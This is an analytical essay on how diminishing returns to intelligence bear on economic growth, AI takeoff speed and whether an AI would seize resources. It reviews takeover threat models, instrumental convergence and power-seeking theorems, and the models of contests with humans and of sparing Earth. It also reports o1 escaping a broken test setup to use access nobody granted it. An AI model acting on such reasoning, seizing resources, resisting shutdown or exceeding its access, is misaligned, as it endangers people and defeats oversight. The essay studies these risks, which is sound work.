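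Growth also requires demand for the output, and one reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb at least three doublings of output. After that, growth would depend on owners who wanted more industry for its own sake or governments that wanted weapons.

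### The economists' forecasts

Most economists expect far slower growth. According to Binder, a widely cited forecast by a Nobel laureate put AI's contribution to American output at only about 1% over ten years because it effectively assumed that AI would not improve after 2023. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make a stronger case for caution. They find that in key American industries, machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. Like Benjamin Jones, they argue that slowly improving tasks, which they call weak links, hold back overall growth. Trammell and Korinek also warn that automating research may not be enough to transform growth.

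These arguments are strongest for an economy in which people still do some essential work. Binder's calculation assumes that they do none, and its growth comes from adding machines rather than improving them. He concludes that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and he allows that they may be right. In August 2026, he wrote that AI was not yet close to doing everything people do, and that he had failed to automate his own job.

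The forecasts also measure different things. Economists usually predict the market value of everything an economy produces, while Binder counts physical output. If robots made a hundred times as much steel and the price fell to a hundredth of its earlier level, spending on steel would stay the same. Measured growth could then look modest while the supply of machines and electricity doubled every year or two.

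## What do diminishing returns imply for the speed of AI takeoff?

Binder's forecasts of industrial growth start from AI that can already do every job. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level, and its speed depends largely on how much AI can contribute to AI research. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that takeoff would be fast and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

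That conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore recast Good's argument as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much capability an AI gains when it uses its existing capability to improve itself.

A feedback loop's strength determines whether it keeps growing, but its speed also depends on its delays. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average below one, it would have levelled off. It grew so slowly because a few of the neutrons were released late, by decaying fragments of split atoms. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have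 doubled every tenth of a second.

### A simple model of self-improvement

Suppose that capability C grows at a rate equal to C to the power k:

dC/dt = C^k

Suppose an AI system's capability, C, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of C^k per year. If k is 1, a system with twice the capability improves twice as fast. If k is below 1, it improves less than twice as fast, so returns on reinvestment diminish. After t years, capability is C = [1 + (1 − k)·t]^(1/(1−k)), or e^t when k is 1.

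| k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Capability after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1,024 |
| 1 | the same | 2.7 | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 4 | infinite | – |

Diminishing returns slow growth but don't stop it. At k = 0.5, capability reaches 36 after ten years and 2,601 after a hundred. At k = 1.5, it becomes infinite after two years, so some limit missing from the model would take effect first. The cases are hard to tell apart early on. After one year, capability at k = 1 is only about a fifth higher than at k = 0.5, but after ten years it is about 600 times as high.

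Returns could be much worse than any fixed power above zero suggests. In a January 2018 post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten considered a system that improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its capability. A system that started at 1 would never improve, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. With natural logarithms, one that started at 2 would reach about 23.5 after ten years and 495 after a hundred. This growth is only slightly faster than linear, too slow to be called an explosion.

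### When research gets harder but goes faster

The value of k for AI research depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. In an example from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a fixed stock of chips runs one automated researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers.

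If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

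Forethought summarises this as r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Under these assumptions k = 2 − 1/r, so an r of two thirds gives k = 0.5 and an r of 2 gives k = 1.5.

Past estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's central figures are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. But researchers made those gains while their computers were improving, which let them run more experiments. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its own estimate for AI software from a range of 1–4 to 0.5–2.

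### Three feedback loops

AI could also improve itself through better chips or more chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares these routes with software improvements. The last column of the table gives the possible increase in effective computing power (chips and algorithms combined).

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
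|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | 10¹² to 10¹³ times |
| Chip technology | Chip research and design | Adapting factories and making new chips: many months | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them | Building new factories: years | 80% | 10⁵ times on Earth |

The chances are rough guesses that leave out regulation and conflict, and each covers one loop alone. Forethought puts the chance at 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and at 90% for all three loops.

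*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains where the last column comes from. A person learns from birth to adulthood with about 10²⁴ brain operations, while training an AI at the level of top humans might take 10²⁹, so software could become about 10⁵ times as efficient just by matching the brain. Better teaching material, and algorithms better than those evolution found, might multiply that by another 10⁴ to 10¹². The estimate of 10¹³ is the midpoint of the resulting range, 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, and assumes that an operation on a chip is about as useful as one in a brain.

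The limit on chip efficiency has a firmer basis. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature, and each operation erases roughly ten bits, so chips could become about three million times as efficient before reaching the limit. Chips of the present kind can probably become only about 200 times as efficient. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go beyond Landauer's limit, but nobody knows whether it can work at scale.

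For chip production, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI could use a hundred times its present share of electricity and that solar power could raise the world's energy supply 3,000-fold. The estimate of sunlight on land discussed earlier allows only about a 300-fold increase in energy supply, which would reduce the room for growth on Earth to about 30,000-fold. Capturing all the Sun's output would increase that roughly another billion-fold.

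Returns in AI research can be very different from returns in physical industry. Software might become a trillion times as efficient on the same chips, whereas the best aluminium smelters are already within a factor of two of their maximum efficiency.

### Capability first, factories later

The difference in delays matters as much as the difference in room for improvement. In Forethought's accelerating example, chips that ran one automated researcher at the start would run about 150 after seven months. In that time, an automated industry that doubled every year would grow by about half, and industry growing at the recent American rate of 3.4% a year would grow by about 2%. Capability could therefore jump while mines, power stations and factories barely changed.

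The jump in capability might also be in abilities that are of little use in running a mine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that have economic value. A computer can check within hours whether a new algorithm runs faster, so AI might improve rapidly at such work while still lacking data on how to manage a copper mine. AI research could then accelerate without faster growth in the wider economy.

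Some narrow gains would also end quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues call these growth spurts. Suppose a training run divides its computing equally between two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's computing needs, the whole run would be only twice as efficient.

Yudkowsky describes how an AI might avoid the physical delay. After improving its own software, the AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which promised delivery within 72 hours. It then uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of many proteins, but nobody has used it to build such factories. Predicting a shape turned out to be much easier than designing a working machine, so the scenario depends on further advances in design that may need many slow experiments.

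Once AI and robots can build everything they are made of, however, the slowest loop is the most likely to keep accelerating. Twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, which already gives k = 1, and any improvement in the robots raises k further. Growth could therefore accelerate eventually even if software returns diminish steeply. In one scenario Forethought considers, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further acceleration has to wait for chips and factories. Takeoff would then have a fast stage of perhaps months, followed by a slower one lasting years.

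### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that even the first stage would go far. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary and thinks it needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered.

He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but for less than one in the 2000s. Automated researchers might remember more than people do, but they would also find that the easy discoveries had already been made. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement becomes large over many rounds.

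Thorstad also finds the arguments for a fast takeoff weak. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat cleverer than average but helped to invent the computer. Thorstad replies that one example from the start of a field, when easy discoveries are plentiful, is no evidence about later progress. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The model assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets more intelligent (k = 2). Bostrom supported this assumption with the steady doubling of computer power, treating the effort behind it as constant, although the number of chip researchers rose 18-fold.

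The criticism of Bostrom's evidence is correct, but falling research productivity doesn't by itself imply a fizzle. In Forethought's example of accelerating progress, research productivity falls with every doubling. The chip data that Thorstad cites give an r of about 5. With an r that high, progress would have accelerated if chips could have done all their own research, but they couldn't, partly because chip research also needs factories and instruments.

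Bottlenecks are therefore a more serious objection. Thorstad points out that if programmers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it can never run more than ten times as fast. Experiments and training runs could limit AI research in the same way. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the compute that both require. A 30-fold gain in efficiency could let developers train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. This works if lessons from small experiments hold for large models. They often have, but it is uncertain whether small experiments can produce the most important discoveries.

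A fizzle could still be large enough to matter. A company that can train an AI can usually run a huge number of copies on the same chips, so research might speed up a great deal as soon as automation is complete. Suppose software efficiency then doubles in a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total improvement of 32-fold in ten months. Thorstad's arguments are strongest against the prospect of machines that exceed people as much as people exceed mice, and much weaker against an improvement of this size.

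### Does capability rise only with the logarithm of computing power?

Thorstad's last argument is that computers have grown exponentially more powerful while their performance at tasks has improved only linearly. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Felten makes a similar point about chess programs, whose ratings rose almost linearly for more than 30 years while both computers and algorithms improved exponentially.

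A contributor to an online forum on AI estimated that if each tenfold increase in effective computing power adds about 50 IQ points, going from an IQ of 100 to a superintelligent 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases. That would use up all the improvement in chips that Landauer's limit allows, and much of the possible improvement in software. The contributor thinks the gain per tenfold increase could be anywhere from 25 to 100 points, and IQ has no clear meaning so far above the human range.

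A straight line can still represent large practical gains, because the chess scale is itself logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one, and a player 800 points above has odds of about a hundred to one. Each equal gain in rating therefore multiplies the odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor. The forum contributor similarly argues that the gap in IQ between the two sides matters in a contest, and that an AI 100 points ahead of people could reliably find problems that it could solve and they couldn't.

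Proportional returns are possible even when capability rises only with the logarithm of computing power. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each tenfold increase in effective computing power adds about 15 points. But AI revenue has also risen about tenfold for every 15 points, so these figures, taken at face value, imply that revenue has grown in proportion to effective computing power.

The speed of takeoff depends largely on how much each point speeds up further research. Felten's argument holds only if the logarithm applies to research too. He thinks designing machines is plausibly like chess in this respect, but says nobody can know for sure. The estimates of r suggest that returns so far have been much better than logarithmic, since efficiency has doubled with roughly each doubling of total research. But these estimates cover a limited period, and returns could worsen as software approaches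 its limits.

### Measuring the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop directly. With a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of chips, AI progress keeps accelerating if the product of three numbers is above 1: how much algorithms improve with research effort, how much research effort rises with AI capability, and how much capability rises with better algorithms.

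Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a tenfold rise in effort brings a tenfold rise in efficiency, which adds about 15 points to the Epoch index. To keep the loop going, those 15 points have to make research ten times as productive, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. They estimate from engineers' reports of AI's help that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 15 points, that makes research a little under four times as productive. The loop is then about 60% as strong as it needs to be, which corresponds to a k of roughly 0.6 if efficiency rises in proportion to total research. They also find signs that the loop is getting stronger.

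Plausible changes to the inputs can reverse the result. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, and the loop is already strong enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than they assume, each unit of effort achieves less than they estimated and the threshold rises. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who worked on the estimate, called it "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

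Watching how fast AI improves won't settle the question either. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) divides how much each improvement boosts later research by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, small gains amplify themselves. But more money and chips can make progress fast even when the ratio is below 1, and progress may look ordinary at first when the ratio is just above 1. Delays also limit how fast gains can grow. With a ratio of 2 and three months between models, an initial gain can't double faster than every three months, however much computing power a company adds.

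Burtsev's model also implies that companies can form a self-amplifying loop together even if none of them has one alone. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. The combined ratio is 1.1, so an estimate based on one company's internal data could miss the acceleration. But as research approaches the limits of a method, the ratio falls below 1 again, and the acceleration ends unless someone finds a better method.

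Direct tests of AI research are still small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, mostly because many ideas failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, but the models made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easiest improvements.

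Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent working on an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many researchers think such agents can now reach only the low-hanging fruit, the improvements that are easiest to find. If so, each new model might bring a burst of progress that ends when it has found the improvements within its reach, and progress would continue at that pace only if new models kept finding harder ones.

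Records of how much researchers use AI are more plentiful but less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves to using chatbots for short snippets, and then to using agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Neither figure measures how much faster the research itself went, and at the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on AI grew far faster than output.

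## Would diminishing returns make an AI less likely to seize resources?

Diminishing returns to intelligence can give an AI more reason to acquire resources, including by taking mines or power stations from people, because an agent that gains little by thinking harder may gain a lot from another power station. Diminishing returns also limit how well the AI could acquire those resources. An AI whose goal needs few resources has much less reason to want more.

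### Why most goals need resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2008 lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess while off. It would also have a reason to break into other computers and copy itself, since its goal gives no weight to the people who own them. Omohundro argued that space, time, free energy and matter are useful for almost every goal.

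His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft and murder among the ways to get resources that belong to others. It also predicts that such systems will use what they already have more efficiently, which need not harm anyone. But this option runs out near physical limits. Once an aluminium smelter uses close to the minimum energy per tonne that thermodynamics allows, an AI running it can make more metal only by using more electricity.

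*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

Philosophers disagree about how much this predicts. J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires, and found no better than even odds that such an agent would choose to acquire resources. A reader objected that his models leave out actions such as acquiring resources now to use later. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the claim that power is useful for most goals contains some truth but may have limited predictive value. For example, we can't predict whether a particular person will rob a bank just from knowing that money is useful for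 most goals.

### A theorem about taking

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model in which the world consists of separate regions. At each step the agent spends resources on actions in each region, and these actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent values the final state of each region, adds up the values, and follows the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value.

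Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. A "cheap lunch" is a plan in that region that may need some resources to get started but preserves them and produces extra, as a solar panel repays the energy that went into making it. The main theorem says that every optimal plan produces new resources in the people's region if three conditions hold:

1. The agent can spare what the cheap lunch needs at the start.
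2. The proceeds are enough to carry out some plan in the other regions.
3. That plan achieves more than the agent could achieve without any resources from the people's region.

A second result covers an agent that cares somewhat about the people's region. The conclusion still holds if the extra resources improve the other regions by more than Δu, the difference in value between the best and worst states of the people's region.

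The theorem shows only that the agent takes something, possibly very little. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add a toy example in which it takes almost everything. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit for one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If the other regions contain enough zeros, the agent burns every bit in the people's region, or all but one. Even an agent that cares about the people's region rewrites it to suit its own values and burns the rest.

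These results depend on an agent that foresees the outcome of every plan and always picks the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can do this, and that their model covers other powerful agents only if the first agent can predict their actions. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* criticises this theorem and others like it. The theorem is most useful as a list of what would have to be false for an AI to leave people's resources alone.

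### When machines are worth more than thoughts

The theorem doesn't include intelligence, so it can't show how diminishing returns would change the motive to seize resources. Kording and Marinescu's model can be used for this because it includes both intelligence (I) and physical inputs (P). Suppose the two have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. When I and P are both 1, an extra unit of either raises output by the same amount. When I is 100 and P is still 1, an extra unit of physical input raises output 10,000 times as much as an extra unit of intelligence.

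A small addition of physical input (P) is worth (I/P)^(1/σ) times as much as an equally small addition of intelligence (I), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If I is 100 times P and σ = 2, the ratio is 10, so an agent with far more intelligence than machinery would gain more from adding machinery even if one could replace the other fairly easily. This imbalance is likely if AI arrives before robots do. Forethought expects an industrial explosion to begin in a world that already has much greater cognitive capabilities.

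An AI could use the ratio to decide how to spend its next hour, but not how much risk to take. A second unit of physical input would add 2.3 to output at σ = 2, compared with 1.9 at σ = 0.5. Low elasticity therefore makes acquiring resources more attractive than thinking without increasing the output gained from those resources.

An AI that wants more resources might earn them instead of stealing them. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* considers an AI that can either improve its own software or work for money to buy hardware. Its capability rises with S^α·H^β, where S is software and H is hardware. To raise its capability fastest, the AI should spend a share β/(α + β) of its effort earning money, whatever hardware costs. That share is half if the exponents are equal and three quarters if β is three times α. In this model, the need for physical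 inputs ties the AI to the wider economy and makes it less likely to advance rapidly on its own.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent would also trade, but only while trade brought in more resources than force. Diminishing returns don't determine which brings in more.

### Goals that enough resources can satisfy

If an AI only has to keep one greenhouse at 20 degrees, the third condition of the theorem fails once the AI has a heater, some electricity and perhaps a spare heater, because taking more resources would not improve the result. An AI that wants as many greenhouses as possible benefits as much from the billionth as from the first.

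The difference matters most when taking resources is risky. Suppose an AI can either safely keep 1% of the world's resources or try to seize everything and end up with nothing if it fails. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

| How the AI values resources | Value of its 1%, compared with owning everything | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 1% | above 1% |
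| By the square root of the amount | 10% | above 10% |
| 1% is all it needs | 100% | never worthwhile |
| 99% of the value comes from having that 1%, and the rest grows in proportion | 99.01% | above 99.01% |

An AI is therefore more cautious if its goal has diminishing returns to resources, but diminishing returns to intelligence don't have this effect. The last row is important because a trained AI might have many goals. A single unlimited goal would be enough to make it seek more resources, though not to make it gamble for them.

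A satiable AI might still seize resources to protect what it has. If it thought people had a 10% chance of switching it off before it finished, it would prefer a takeover with a 95% chance of success to waiting. It might also take resources if doing so had no downside for it. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to recount them. Each recount would be worth much less than the last, but the AI would keep going if it had no better use for those resources.

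*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that many takeover plans take a long time, so they suit only an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI that cares only about answering a question within the hour would gain nothing from a mine that opens in three years.

Yudkowsky doubts that AI companies would stop at modest systems. His essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The computer that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target with a command that revealed the secret it was looking for. In doing so, o1 used computing resources that nobody had meant to give it, though only to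 finish its task. Yudkowsky argues that training on hard problems produces this kind of persistence, and that a company with an easygoing AI would replace it with a more profitable one.

An AI can be persistent without having unlimited goals, though. The o1 model had no further use for the control system once it had the secret. The chess program Stockfish, another of Yudkowsky's examples, contests every pawn but has no goal beyond checkmate. His stronger point is that the easiest option for a lazy AI might be to build a tireless one to do its work, and the new AI might not share its limits.

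### Contests reward small advantages

Resources that already have an owner add another complication, because taking them is a contest. In a simple model, an agent that is s times as strong as its rival wins with probability

s^m / (s^m + 1),

where m measures how decisive an advantage is. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength (m = 1), a 10% advantage gives a 52% chance. If strength counts to the tenth power, the same advantage gives 72%, and at the thirtieth power it gives 95%.

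Steeply diminishing returns to intelligence may therefore not protect the weaker side. Suppose strength grows as capability to the power 0.1, so that an AI ten times as capable as its rival is only 26% stronger. At m = 10 the two exponents cancel (0.1 × 10 = 1), and the AI's odds of winning are ten to one. It would probably win the resources even though its extra capability would hardly increase what anyone could make from them.

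The value of m surely differs between kinds of contest. In computer security, one flaw can expose thousands of machines, so a slightly better attacker may win nearly everything. In a war of attrition, the side with more factories can absorb many mistakes. The Spanish conquests that *How smart could a superintelligence get?* cites suggest a high m, though they don't isolate the effect of intelligence.

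Fighting also destroys some of the resources being fought over. Imagine that an AI and its human rivals each hold half the world's resources, that the AI is 10% stronger, and that a war would destroy a fifth of everything. At m = 1, the AI can expect 42% of the original total from a war, which is less than the half it already has. At m = 10, it can expect 58%, so it would do better by fighting than by keeping its half. But a deal that gave the AI 60% and people 40% would be better for both than war, because people could expect only 22% from fighting.

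*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that powerful agents with different goals usually settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference. The example suggests why, but it also shows that such a peace requires each side to believe the other will keep the bargain. If the AI doubles its strength every year, people may not trust a deal made today, and whoever expects to be weaker next year has a reason to fight now.

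### Outgrowing rivals without a fight

A country or an AI could also become dominant by multiplying its own resources without taking anyone else's. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative, asks whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way. Bostrom uses that term for a lead large enough for complete world domination.

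If every economy grows at the same percentage rate, their shares of world output stay the same. But growth may speed up as an economy gets larger, for example if having more robots helps it learn faster how to build them. Suppose one country has 60% of the world's output, the other countries form a single trading bloc with 40%, and each side's growth rate rises with the square root of its size. By the time the first country has grown 100-fold, the bloc has grown only about 14-fold, and the country's share has risen to 91%.

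This explains why Davidson thinks a country needs to start with more than half of world output, unless it has some other advantage. With less than half, it would be the smaller side whenever the others traded with one another. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States, with about a quarter of world output today, would only need to double its share to reach half.

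A head start can make up for a small share of world output. If a country with 10% of world output doubled its output every year while output elsewhere stayed constant, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in just over three years. Starting from 1%, it would take about six and a half years. A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought even a small nation could overtake the rest with a lead of years, or possibly months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo. Davidson worries that technology would spread to rivals through trade, but the reader expected fewer leaks once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets.

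Outgrowing rivals could also bring military superiority. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and MacAskill, suggests that having twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, but doubling output brings such a lead only if technology advances too. A country that doubles its output by copying existing factories can make twice as many of today's tanks, but not the tanks of 30 years from now.

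Diminishing returns to intelligence would help established owners in this kind of competition. If extra intelligence adds little, growth depends on how many machines each side already has, and a new AI starts with none. It would have to earn, borrow or take its first factories.

### Races in space

Almost all the energy and matter within reach is in space, where no one owns it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab these resources among the challenges that fast progress would bring, and recommends starting early on a legal framework for property claims.

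A small lead could decide such a race. If solar collectors in orbit doubled every month, a country that started a year before its rival would have 4,096 times as many. It might claim everything still unclaimed without taking anything the rival already owned.

The Sun's mass might be as valuable as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with its mass and energy. A civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible might therefore want to take the Sun apart rather than just surround it with mirrors.

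Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop this expansion. Growth in space is at most roughly cubic, so an agent that discounts the future exponentially gives almost no present value to the galaxies it would reach in a hundred million years. But Bostrom points out that the agent also discounts the resources needed to reach them by the same factor. If a probe uses one unit of resources and soon brings in ten, launching it is as good a use of resources in the distant future as it is today. An agent would stop only if what the probe found were of no use for its goal.

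### Would a superintelligence spare the Earth?

In an essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky disputes an argument some people find reassuring, that a superintelligence with a whole solar system to use might not bother with one small planet. He calculates how much energy a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, out of a sphere of area 4πd², where d is its distance from the Sun. The share lost is therefore r²/4d², or about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

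Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its solar collectors for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks, because he has other uses for the money. Likewise, a superintelligence that didn't care about people would do slightly better without the gap. The argument is correct on this limited point, since the small size of the sacrifice wouldn't give the superintelligence a reason to make it if it didn't value the result at all.

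One reply is that people could pay for their sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each makes more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. But this assumes that both countries keep their land and workers. A superintelligence could instead take the sunlight and use it to make things it values more than anything people could offer. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many owners no longer thought that work was worth the cost of feeding them.

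Trade is a stronger reply in the early stages, when an AI still needs people to run mines and repair power lines. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that cooperation may be the easiest way to get resources while the AI isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Another reply is that the AI might care about people a little. A contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* argues that humans would together devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weaker agents. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times what the AI would lose through the gap. Eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, use only 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, although growing their food takes more.

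Whether an AI that cared slightly about people would spare them again depends on the shape of its goal. An AI that placed a fixed value on the survival of the people who already exist, equal to a millionth of everything it could have, would spare them. One that valued every happy being equally might replace people with smaller beings that needed less energy. Another contributor to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* expects AIs to spend most of their resources competing with one another, which would leave little for kindness.

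Also, the sunlight that reaches the Earth is a tiny share of an AI's supply only if the AI already controls the Sun's output. An AI that ran on all of today's data centres would have about 50 gigawatts, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth is over three million times that. It would give up the most by sparing the Earth before it could expand into space, because it would still need the Earth's mines, land and factories. Its waste heat could make the planet uninhabitable for people.

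Even then, the AI could limit the damage by growing more slowly until it had moved its industry into space. One forum contributor guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay the AI by a month rather than a year. By Ord's figures, a month's delay loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe, which is less than the AI would lose by leaving the gap for sunlight. But if a rival's industry doubles every year, a month's delay makes the rival 6% larger. If the odds of winning a contest equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths raised to the tenth power, the rival then has a 64% chance of winning. Competition is therefore a better reason to expect an AI to wreck the Earth than the value of the Earth's own resources.

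The prospect of human resistance could make an AI either more or less likely to seize resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* expects a takeover to kill a large share of humanity but considers extinction unlikely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, replies that people would fight back, so either relatively few would die or everyone would. An AI that expected years of sabotage might prefer to bargain, or it might decide to remove the danger completely. Bostrom notes that people might be threats as well as physical resources. They could, for example, build a second superintelligence.

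### Digital, industrial and space scenarios

Scenarios in which an AI seizes resources differ mainly in the physical bottleneck that it would have to pass.

| Scenario | What the AI takes first | Main bottleneck | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Computing time, money and online accounts | The number of existing chips and the electricity to run them | About 50 gigawatts in all data centres |
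| Industrial | Factories, mines and robots | The time it takes to build more of them | About 650 terawatts of new heat for each degree of warming |
| Space | Launch sites, then matter from other planets | A factory that can copy itself away from the Earth | The Sun's output, about 2 × 10¹³ times present human power use |

Better thinking helps most in the digital scenario, because an AI can break into a computer without building anything. But stealing chips wouldn't increase the world's supply of them, and people could still cut the power. To keep its computers running, the AI would need people or robots to maintain them.

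The industrial scenario is slower and harder to hide. Binder's estimates imply that even a fully automated economy would take months or years to double, and it would need ore, land and roads that others already own. An AI would therefore have good reasons to work through a company or a government at first. If more thinking added little to growth, the AI would depend on such partners for longer.

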